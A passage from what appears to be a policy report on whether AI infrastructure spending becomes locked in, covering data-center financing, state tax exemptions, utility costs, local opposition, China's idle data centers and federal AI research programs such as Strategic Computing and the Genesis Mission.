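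OpenAI has also turned toward leasing, which Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* described as a move away from Stargate. The change is smaller than that description suggests, because Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips at all six main Stargate sites. Leasing changes who loses money if nobody wants the computers, but it reduces construction only if the owners are more cautious than OpenAI would have been.

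The New Mexico campus has had more serious trouble, mostly with its power supply. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced the delays for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The original plan was to run the campus on two gas-fired plants, each with emissions just below the level that triggers a stricter review. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay below that level. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal officials began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to 2029. In June, Oracle still told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

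In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from meeting its obligations. The notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus is not running by 2028, Wheatley reported, citing Bloomberg. It has not so far released Oracle from the lease. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl said the financial commitments had not changed.

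Nvidia's decision about the Ohio campus comes closer to staged funding. Nvidia had proposed to guarantee as much as $250 billion of financing, but in August it cut this to less than $120 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The smaller guarantee covers the first 5 of the 10 gigawatts, and Nvidia will consider the rest later. The guarantee per gigawatt hardly changed, from about $25 billion to just under $24 billion. Nvidia had split one decision into two and could learn something before making the second. This limits Nvidia's losses, but the developer could still build the second half if it found another guarantor.

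OpenAI may soon make a larger change. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* reported in November that the company was discussing its capacity expectations for the following year, after candidates who favored restrictions on data centers won elections. It would be a course correction if OpenAI lowered its total planned capacity rather than looking for places more open to data centers.

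### Why the forecasts barely moved

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the American data-center capacity due that year would be late or canceled. The claim was based on a count by the research firm Sightline Climate, which found about 12 gigawatts due in 2026 and only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for themselves. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1 percent for capacity that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for rented capacity.

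The two counts differ largely because many announced projects barely exist. One developer promised a 5-gigawatt "Data City" in Texas, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026. Satellite images showed no work at the site, and the company's website had little on it except a contact button. Dropping such a project saves almost nothing because nobody has spent much on it.

Texas has found an inexpensive way to separate serious data-center projects from speculative ones. By April 2026, large users, mostly data centers, had asked the state's grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts of connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. A new state law requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for a study and to prove that they control their site. Speculative applications have since slowed. The fee is trivial for a company planning to spend billions, but it deters applicants who were only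 reserving a place in line.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in discrediting free ones, but its detailed account of individual sites is still more convincing than a count of press releases. A stable forecast for the end of 2026 is weak evidence about lock-in, though, because most of the capacity due by then was already well under construction, and finishing a project at that stage is usually right even if demand has weakened. Capacity due in 2028 or later would be a better test, because the owners have spent less on it and would save more by stopping.

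Another, simpler reason companies have not stopped is that AI kept beating the forecasts, so the main argument for building did not weaken. The changes of 2026 came from problems with power, permits and finance. They show that companies will rearrange a plan they still believe in, which is much easier than abandoning one.

### How private commitments could become public

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government backstop could "really drop the cost of the financing" for chips and data centers. She withdrew the remark that evening. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quoted her as saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its commitments.

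Her original point about cost was correct. If lenders see a 10 percent chance of losing half of a $100 billion loan, they will charge about $5 billion to cover that expected loss. A government guarantee removes the need for that charge by moving the risk to taxpayers. The guarantee may look free for years, as it did with the Great Plains coal-gas plant until the owners defaulted.

OpenAI had already asked for other help. In his October letter, Lehane wanted Congress to extend the tax credit for chip plants to AI data centers. At the current rate of 35 percent, a one-gigawatt campus costing $41 billion would receive a credit of about $14 billion if the full cost qualified. Unlike a guarantee, the credit would cost the public money even if the campus succeeded. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of products such as transformers and electrical steel.

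Elizabeth Warren read the request more broadly, writing in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published that November that OpenAI wanted guarantees for its own data centers. OpenAI didn't ask for that in its October letter. Its March 2025 letter is better evidence for her claim. Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted OpenAI as seeking "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" in that letter for companies building AI infrastructure.

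Warren also suspected OpenAI of deliberately tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied wanting a bailout. Warren offered no direct evidence of a plan, but the danger exists even without one. If lenders expect a rescue, they will lend at lower rates and with less scrutiny, and a government facing the resulting crash may by then find that a rescue is the better choice.

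Any case for a rescue would probably include a race argument, which would be weaker than it sounds because bankruptcy does not destroy a data center. A new owner can buy it at a low price and keep it running, as Basin Electric did with the Great Plains plant, and the computers would still be in the United States. The government might have good reasons to protect banks or pension funds from a wave of defaults, but it could keep the country's computing power without protecting the shareholders of AI companies. However, a crash would make investors reluctant to fund new construction, which would matter to a government that believed the race was close.

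The proposed federal stakes in AI developers would tie the government to these companies in a different way. As with Intel, the government would share in any profits, which is reasonable if taxpayers are likely to bear some of the losses anyway. But the government may also have to decide whether a developer's models are too dangerous to release. Delaying a release could lower the value of the government's own shares, and investors might take any new safety rule as a sign that the government had bad news about the company. A stake in an AI developer could therefore weaken the government's supervision of it, whereas the main risk with Intel is that the government favors one chipmaker over its competitors.

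OpenAI has also endorsed the SPEED Act, a bill meant to shorten federal environmental reviews. Faster permits can rescue a troubled project whose contracts have strict deadlines, though they are not a bailout because taxpayers don't take on anyone's debts. They may also expose people living nearby to more pollution, and they remove delays that are sometimes useful. In New Mexico, the dispute over the pipeline has given Oracle more time to see how demand develops before it installs tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nobody planned the delay for that purpose, and if demand keeps rising, it will only have added to the project's costs.

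### Is the capacity useful on any timeline?

Defenders of the build-out can reply that it hardly matters when very powerful AI arrives, because people and companies already pay for AI, so data centers will earn money even if progress slows. By contrast, the missiles of the 1960s had no customers and Concorde had almost none.

This argument is much stronger in late 2026 than it was when Son spoke at the White House. OpenAI's weekly users doubled between March and October 2025, to more than 800 million, though most paid nothing. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion. Lenders provided much of the debt for Anthropic's computers in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, so their bet on growth has gone well so far. Microsoft's decision to take the site next to Abilene is further evidence of demand.

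Current revenue could support a build-out the size of Stargate's first six sites. If two-thirds of their $254.6 billion cost goes on computers that last five years, and the rest on assets that last twenty, the sites will lose about $38 billion of value a year. Electricity, staff and interest would add to that, but companies with $100 billion in revenue could cover the total if they had few other large costs.

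The industry's plans are much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which would be a larger share than the American railroad or electrification booms took. Scaled up in proportion, the J.P. Morgan estimate that Chen cited implies that this investment would require about $1.3 trillion a year in AI revenue, 13 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. The comparison is rough because other companies also earn money from AI, and some of the projects in Van Nieuwerburgh's total may never get built. But the plans clearly depend on years of rapid growth, and in December Fortune relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

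So the reply works well for existing data centers, which only have to cover their running costs. A new campus has to earn back its whole cost, and being useful is not enough for that. The 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio would cost around $410 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. It makes sense only if demand keeps growing very fast. The most likely reason for such growth is that AI soon becomes much more capable, so the timelines still matter for projects of that size.

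The reply is also less reassuring if AI becomes too dangerous to develop at full speed. A government could let the computers run existing models but not train stronger ones. But OpenAI and its partners borrowed money and signed leases expecting to sell a better product each year. Oracle would still owe rent in New Mexico for 18 years, and would have a strong financial reason to oppose any limit that made its chips less valuable.

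## State and local subsidies for data centers

A state that has promised data centers decades of tax relief has less freedom to change course than OpenAI had in 2026, when it could drop a planned expansion and move the demand elsewhere. Forty American states subsidize data centers, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year in tax revenue. Several states closed their exemptions to newcomers in 2026, partly because residents had turned against data centers, but most of these states let existing beneficiaries keep theirs.

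### How the exemption works

Virginia waives sales tax on servers, routers, cooling equipment and backup generators for data-center operators that sign an agreement with the state, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). In most places, the operator must promise to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs. The exemption also covers the operator's tenants and equipment bought later to upgrade or replace the original machines.

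The replacement clause is expensive because data centers replace their computers about every five years. The 200-megawatt campus described earlier would hold $5.6 billion of computers and related equipment. Companies in Virginia saved about 5.9 percent on exempt purchases in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the campus's owner would save about $330 million on each full set of equipment. If the campus opened in 2026 and prices stayed the same, an exemption ending in 2035 would cover two sets and save the owner about $660 million, while one lasting until 2050 would cover five sets and save $1.6 billion.

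A state that exempts replacement servers from tax keeps losing revenue even if nobody builds another data center, and each new data center adds to the replacements that will go untaxed. Washington State's governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year by taxing replacement servers, and expects a little over $25 million from ending the remaining tax break for new data centers (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*).

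States have been bad at forecasting the cost of these exemptions. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion (Seattle DJC, *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers as tech firms face pressure*, 2026). LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, attributed the errors to the industry's rapid growth. Unlike a grant program, an open-ended exemption has no budget that runs out. Fourteen states do not disclose what their exemptions cost, so the public cannot compare the cost with the forecast (News From The States, *Many states don't report losses*).

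Defenders of the exemption object to calling it a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment, and rightly so, because a sales tax is meant to fall on consumers and taxing a company's machines as well as its products taxes the same thing twice. This is a fair argument for exempting all business equipment, but it is less persuasive for a rule like Virginia's, which taxes a small company that buys one server for its office but exempts a company that buys $150 million worth of them.

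### What Virginia pays and gets

Virginia's legislature approved its exemption in 2008, and companies began using it in 2010. Lawmakers later extended it to 2035. A 2023 law lets an operator keep it until 2040 by investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 by investing $100 billion and creating 2,500.

The figures below come from the tax department and three reports in Virginia Business. The operators' figures include local taxes, which the state's lower figures probably leave out.

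| Fiscal year | Cost by the state's figures | Savings reported by operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $685 million | |
| 2024 | $1.0 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 2025 | $1.6 billion | $1.94 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.3 billion | |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.35 billion | |
| 2032 (forecast) | Up to $1.79 billion | |

Virginia's forecasts look low. The subsidy's cost more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, yet the state expects to lose less in 2027 than it did in 2025. Either the forecasts count the tax differently or Virginia is underestimating the cost, as Ohio did.

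A November 2026 review by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which audits state programs for Virginia's legislature, found that the state's tax exemption saved data centers an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while the business it attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes. The state therefore got back 22 cents for each dollar of tax it gave up, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). JLARC had earlier estimated 48 cents, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026).

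The exemption does better on jobs. Each $1 million in lost tax produced 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy, according to Scott (2026), in *JLARC*. By the earlier estimate, only grants created more jobs for the money. But few of the jobs are in running data centers. Operators invested $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and reported hiring 1,610 people themselves, or one for every $30 million. JLARC's 2024 study credited the industry with 74,000 jobs across the state, and the University of Virginia's Cooper Center explained that the main benefit came from construction. Many of these jobs therefore depend on continued building and would disappear if it stopped, even if every existing data center stayed open.

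The tax department's report is much more favorable than JLARC's. It estimates that the investments of 2024 and 2025 will produce $1.70 in tax over five years for each dollar given up. The two estimates differ mostly because they count different revenue. About two-thirds of the department's total goes to cities and counties, whose revenue is not included in JLARC's figure of 22 cents. If only state revenue is counted, the department's figure is 53 cents.

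Both sets of figures depend on how much of the investment would have come to Virginia anyway. The department assumes 10 percent, based on a 2019 JLARC study. On that assumption, Virginia and its localities would be $1.25 billion worse off without the exemption. But the department's figures imply that the exemption stops paying for itself if more than about a quarter of the investment would have come anyway. WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* reported that Georgia's auditors put that share at 70 percent for their state. If the same were true in Virginia, the exemption would lose almost $4 billion over the period.

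Virginia's true share is hard to know. The 10 percent estimate is older than the AI boom, and companies short of electricity now have fewer places to build. A tax on replacement servers is also less likely to drive out an operator whose building and power connection are already in Virginia. The operator could still put its newest chips in another state, though, and let the old campus run down.

States compete for data centers partly because their neighbors do. This resembles the race argument on a smaller scale, but moving a campus from Ohio to Virginia does not improve the country's position against China.

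### The 2026 budget fight

In 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's data center tax exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House of Delegates refused, and the regular session ended without a budget. Dogwood's *Billion dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* reported that the governor and the House wanted to protect the state's reputation with business.

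In June the two sides in Virginia agreed to keep the exemption and put a new tax on the energy that data centers use. The tax should raise $1.2 billion over two years, about 45 percent of what the state expects the exemption to cost in that time. A company deciding where to build cares about its whole tax bill, so the new tax makes the exemption worth less even though the state kept it as promised. The deal was still a course correction because, unlike Britain with Concorde, Virginia found a way to recover some of the money without openly breaking its promise.

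### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024 the data centers paid $733 million in property taxes, a third of the county's property tax revenue. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reported that the county expected $1.3 billion from them this year.

Much of this money comes from an annual tax on the computers, which lose value quickly. If a county values servers at half their cost in the first year and a tenth in the fifth, its revenue from them falls by four-fifths over that period unless the owner buys new ones. The growth of Loudoun's budget therefore depends on the same purchases that cost Virginia sales tax revenue. A pause in buying would hurt the county within a year or two, long before any data center closed.

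This gives Loudoun a strong reason to defend the exemption. But the county also had to deal with residents living beside the data centers. In March 2025, its supervisors voted to require their approval for new data centers, which the zoning rules had allowed automatically in some areas. The change limits further construction while keeping the revenue from existing data centers.

### Who pays for the power lines

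An electric utility borrows money to build a line or power plant, then recovers the cost from its customers over several decades, along with a profit that regulators set. Regulators divide the bill among groups of customers according to how much each uses the system. If a large customer leaves, the debt remains, and regulators usually divide it among the remaining customers. They can make the utility's shareholders pay if the investment was careless, but carelessness is hard to show when the regulators approved the investment themselves.

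Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data-center campus and recovers the money evenly over 40 years. If the campus closes after 14 years, $650 million is still unpaid. If 2.5 million other customers cover that over the remaining 26 years, each pays $10 a year, not counting interest and the utility's profit. That is a small sum for one campus, but a slump in AI could close many at once. The loss would be smaller if a new tenant or a growing town could use the lines.

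Virginia's data centers were paying their full share of electricity costs in 2024, according to JLARC. But JLARC warned that their growth would probably raise other customers' costs and expose utilities to more financial risk. Customers of Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $37 more a month by 2040, according to Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report*. That estimate covers the cost of supplying a growing industry, so any costs from a wave of closures would be additional.

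Regulators have started to require long-term commitments from large electricity users. Virginia's utility commission decided in November 2025 that new Dominion customers with demand of 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the line capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generating capacity, whether they use it or not. Ohio's regulators approved a similar rule for the utility AEP Ohio, with a minimum payment of 85 percent for up to 12 years.

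These contracts protect households by moving some of the risk to the data-center companies. They also give a company another bill that it must keep paying even if it closes the data center, like Oracle's rent in New Mexico. In the example above, almost two-thirds of the cost would still be unrecovered when the 14-year contract ended.

### Which states changed course

Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to restrict subsidies for data centers, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Eight states passed one, and only Maine repealed all of its data center subsidies. Governors in four more states acted without their legislatures. The table draws on Leddy's *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* (2026), MultiState (2026), Stein's *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment* (2026), and The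 Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*.

| State | What changed in 2026 | Existing beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No subsidies for data centers opening from August 1 | Keep theirs |
| Arizona | No new applications until mid-2029 | Keep theirs |
| Ohio | Governor paused new exemptions | Keep theirs |
| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements | Keep theirs |
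| Massachusetts | Governor paused new applications | Keep theirs |
| New Jersey | Lawmakers moved to cancel the $250 million of credits not yet awarded | One project keeps its $250 million |
| Washington | No exemption for replacement servers from July 1 | Lose it |

Alabama shortened how long companies can use its subsidies, and Oregon paused its own to study them. Nebraska's governor blocked data centers from the state's main incentive program. New York proposed caps on subsidies for individual projects, and its governor halted construction for a year on data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. But Kentucky expanded its exemption in 2025.

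In 2025, Minnesota repealed its sales-tax exemption for data centers' electricity, as the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* noted, but it let the largest data centers keep the exemption for equipment for up to 35 years.

Protecting existing beneficiaries makes a repeal easier to pass because the companies with the most to lose have less reason to fight it. They may even gain an advantage over new competitors, who will have to pay the tax. But this protection also means that closing an exemption saves little at first. Companies in Ohio received about $2 billion in state and local exemptions last year, according to Stein, and will keep receiving them. Only Washington made existing operators pay tax on their next set of servers, which account for most of the future cost.

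### The opposition

Some of a data center's burdens fall heavily on its neighbors, who hear the cooling fans, see the power lines, and worry about their wells and electricity bills. They also live close enough to one another to meet. When a second campus comes to the area, they gain allies and can cite the first campus as an example.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, searched news reports, legal filings and social media for data center projects that met local opposition. It counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over about two years to March 2025. In the next three months, it counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed. The news outlet Heatmap used a stricter definition and found at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024.

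The trend is more reliable than the dollar totals. Data Center Watch counts a delayed project at its full announced price, even if the delay lasts only a few months. Some announced projects, like the Texas "Data City", were never likely to happen. A developer that has lost its financing may blame local opposition instead. A blocked project can also move to another county, so the totals do not measure how much computing capacity the country loses.

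Community opposition has also changed the minds of politicians who once supported the industry. Georgia State Senator Matt Brass said it "probably flipped me 100% on the issue", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. Brass, a Republican, tried to persuade colleagues and a Republican governor to end the tax break. The governor had already blocked one repeal.

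### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. The side favoring limits won on all but one, a review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Newsweek).

Bonatesta (2026) sorted the results for the election reference site Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Twenty measures banned some or all data centers or paused them for six months. Others changed zoning, required a public vote on large projects or demanded financial guarantees. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding. Voters also rejected proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio, and to allow data centers in a valley owned by Boulder City, Nevada.

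A result of 40 to 1 overstates national opposition to data centers, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. But opposition extended beyond those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

Statewide elections are harder to interpret. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end the state's sales-tax exemption, and Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium, defeated Governor Greg Abbott. But Democrats gained more than 260 state legislative seats nationwide that day, so these candidates might have won without mentioning data centers.

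Abbott had also pledged to repeal the exemption, which is better evidence of how far opinion had moved. No major candidate for governor wanted to keep it. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expected the exemption to become the most expensive of its kind in the country. The Texas legislature next meets in 2027, when it can decide whether repeal will apply to companies that already benefit.

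The build-out has therefore created opponents strong enough to win elections. So far they have mostly stopped projects that had not yet been built. None of the 20 bans and moratoriums requires a running data center to close, and a county that depends on one for a third of its property tax is unlikely to want that. Because supporters are strongest where companies have already built, the opposition may lead to fewer new sites and more expansion at existing ones.

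### China's empty data centers

Local governments in China went beyond tax breaks and helped finance and build data centers. In 2022 the central government started the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program to put them in inland regions with cheap land and electricity. After ChatGPT appeared, local officials rushed to approve AI projects, which brought investment to their areas and showed the central government that they were following national priorities.

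*China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reported that developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese news reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that 20 to 30 percent of capacity was in use.

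Neither figure comes from a published audit, and a new data center always takes time to fill. But other evidence also suggests a glut. The monthly rent for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips had fallen from 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Reuters found more than 100 canceled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

Poor location and design explain much of the waste. Many centers were built for training large models, which can be done anywhere, but demand moved toward running finished models, which works better close to users. Some developers had little experience with AI and were more interested in the cheap land, power and loans that came with a project. Scattered centers held older or less suitable chips that few customers wanted, but China did not have too much computing power overall, since American export controls had left its leading AI companies short of the best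 chips.

China's national planning agency responded with a nationwide review and stricter approval rules. To be approved, new projects had to show agreements to buy power and meet a minimum level of use, and small local governments could no longer start their own. These rules came after local governments had spent much of the money.

Officials planned a national network, with a target date of 2028, through which the state telecom companies would sell existing centers' unused capacity. This makes sense by the forward-looking rule, because finding customers raises the value of buildings and chips whose cost is sunk. But the network may not work well, because engineers have to combine Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which run different software, and the centers in the western provinces are far from users on the coast.

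## Federal AI research programs: Strategic Computing and the Genesis Mission

Most of the spending described so far pays for fixed assets such as factories, data centers and power lines. Much of the federal money for AI research instead pays people, who can move to another project when one ends. Research programs should therefore be easier to redirect than construction. Strategic Computing and the Genesis Mission, begun more than forty years apart, offer some evidence.

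DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Strategic Computing in 1983 to build machines that could see, talk and reason. The agency spent about $1 billion over ten years but did not get such machines, and it shifted funding toward faster computers. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI. Its supporters warn about China, as supporters of Strategic Computing warned about Japan.

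### Selling a race with Japan

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, three-stage effort to build computers that reasoned by logic and ran many processors at once. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted more money for chips, computer design and AI. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought the Japanese project would help him get money from Congress, though he did not consider it a major threat.

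Kahn and Cooper named different rivals for different audiences. Kahn's first draft, in September 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan. His May 1983 draft, which had to satisfy Cooper's demand for military relevance, cited the Soviet Union instead. In Congress, Cooper again used Japan as the rival. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said, and he admitted that he had visited the country to gather material for the argument. He and Kahn had come home convinced that Japan was far behind and on the wrong technical path.

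Congress was more alarmed than DARPA. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, co-author of a popular book on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and that DARPA could help the country respond to Japan. A senior aide to another House committee thought the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year was too little. President Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983.

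Cooper and Kahn were right about Japan, whose project ran for its full ten years and failed commercially. The first step in testing for lock-in is to identify when a program's rationale weakened, but the people in charge of Strategic Computing had never believed its public rationale. They supported the program because they thought the research was ready to produce useful results, so it is fairer to judge the program by that rationale.

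### Three machines for the military

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that went to Congress, promised a driverless land vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. These machines were supposed to "pull" the underlying research along. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it was foolish to predict specific uses so early, while Cooper accepted that Washington would not fund the work without such predictions.

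Some experts had doubts from the start. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, sat on a Defense Department panel that reviewed the military uses. He thought AI was less ready than the plan suggested and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody could yet solve.

The Strategic Computing plan put the cost at about $600 million over five years. It gave yearly figures only up to 1986 and left the rest to be "determined by program progress", which could have made later funding conditional on results. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA expected spending to stay at $150 million a year after 1986.

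| Fiscal year | DARPA's expectation in 1983 | Money available to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

The yearly budget limited Strategic Computing, but nobody used it to decide whether the research worked. Over these four years the program got about three-quarters of the money DARPA had expected. In 1985 the shortfall came largely from moving research on a new chip material to the missile-defense program. A deficit-reduction law then forced cuts across the government, and because Reagan exempted missile defense, other military research had to take larger cuts. Congress also reserved $12 million of the 1986 money for a computing center at Syracuse University.

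### What DARPA cut

DARPA's managers had to decide what to drop. Stephen Squires, who ran research on new computer designs, carried out what he called a "ruthless triage". He first ended defense contractors' projects that involved no other part of the Pentagon, then the weaker projects at other companies, and finally the weaker ones at universities. He protected the prototype computers, some of which were already well advanced. Their funding fell by less than 4 percent, while the rest of his budget, including software and programming tools, fell by 86 percent. The managers of AI research spread the cuts more evenly. Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, got one experimental vehicle instead of five.

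The larger change came after the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over the computing office in late 1987. Schwartz thought that AI was possible but that the methods of the time worked only on small problems, and he compared spending more on them to rowing to the moon. DARPA's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz shifted the office's emphasis to computers with many processors, which he thought were about to succeed.

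Schwartz cancelled the driverless vehicle, although it had passed its obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987. He kept a battle-planning system the army was keen to have, increased funding for speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, and began funding neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. These choices look good in hindsight, but they depended heavily on one man's opinion. A Carnegie Mellon researcher remembered Schwartz's review there as one the team was going to fail "regardless of what we did". Robert Simpson, an AI manager at DARPA, kept arguing for his field, and the agency's deputy director restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

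By then Strategic Computing was being absorbed into a new program called high performance computing, which replaced machine intelligence with a list of "grand challenges". Reviewers of Roland and Shiman's book have found Strategic Computing hard to judge. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* criticized the book for not giving a clear verdict, and Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, said the results were mixed, perhaps because many of the goals were premature.

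The new name reflected a course correction, though nobody announced it as one. DARPA kept the parts of the program that worked and stopped or shrank much of the rest. By the forward-looking rule, there was a good case for continuing the working parts. The parallel computers were working, and other defense agencies were paying for some of them. A navy system from the same program could do in 90 minutes what took a fleet's staff 15 hours. A skeptic could still call the new name a form of lock-in, since DARPA went on paying for computer research after giving up the program's stated purpose.

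### Are people easier to redirect than plant?

By the fall of 1987 Strategic Computing had 153 projects at 91 institutions. DARPA could end most of them without hurting the others, whereas half a reactor is useless. Money spent on a building can also reduce the cost of finishing it, but a research team that has spent most of its budget on the wrong method may be no closer to an answer than when it began.

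Research also has high salvage value if the people stay in the field. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the program had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. Those graduates could work on something else when the driverless vehicle project ended. The value falls quickly, though, if a good team breaks up because its next grant is a year late.

Leadership turnover could also explain DARPA's flexibility. Three people ran the computing office between 1985 and 1989, and Schwartz had no stake in Kahn's promises. A laboratory with the same director for twenty years might have defended the vehicle much longer, even though most of its costs were salaries.

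The cuts inside Strategic Computing are better evidence, because one manager, Squires, made them in the same year. He protected machines and gave up software. Cohen and Noll found much the same at Clinch River, where the government cut smaller research projects to pay for the reactor. The Commerce Department recently canceled most of its chip research awards while continuing to pay for plants. So research is easier to redirect, partly because it has weaker defenders. This lets an agency drop a failure, but it also lets the agency take money from good work for a new priority, as critics say the Energy Department did when it started the Genesis Mission.

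### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. The administration compared it to the Manhattan Project and has presented it as part of a wider technological competition with China (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a shared platform that will connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data.

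Unlike the Manhattan Project, the mission began without a budget. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the order committed no money to it. McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that the department also set up an office for AI and quantum technology that month under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. Gil also directs the mission.

The Department of Energy made the first Genesis Mission awards in December 2025, worth $320 million and largely to its own national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In July 2026 it chose 278 more projects through an open competition. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. In total, 342 institutions are taking part (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*).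 Another 18 awards in October brought the department's count for the first year to 297.

The mission has therefore spread much faster than Strategic Computing, which had reached 91 institutions after four years. The mission's geographic reach is less certain. The department said that responses to its call for projects came from all 50 states, but it may not have chosen a project in each one.

About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and companies another $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026). But UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), which counts 20 agencies, explains that the federal commitments include datasets, facilities and future funding opportunities as well as research awards. Companies are giving computing time and access to their models. AIP reported that Google's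 share is $40 million in cloud credits and AI use. Little of this is sunk, since a company can stop giving credits and an agency can use its data for something else.

The companies and universities have also formed a consortium, which grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 in November. Free credits are a cheap way for an AI company to win over scientists who may later pay. This gives the company a reason to defend the mission in Washington, though not a very strong one, because the sums are small compared with its other business.

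### From Phase I to Phase II

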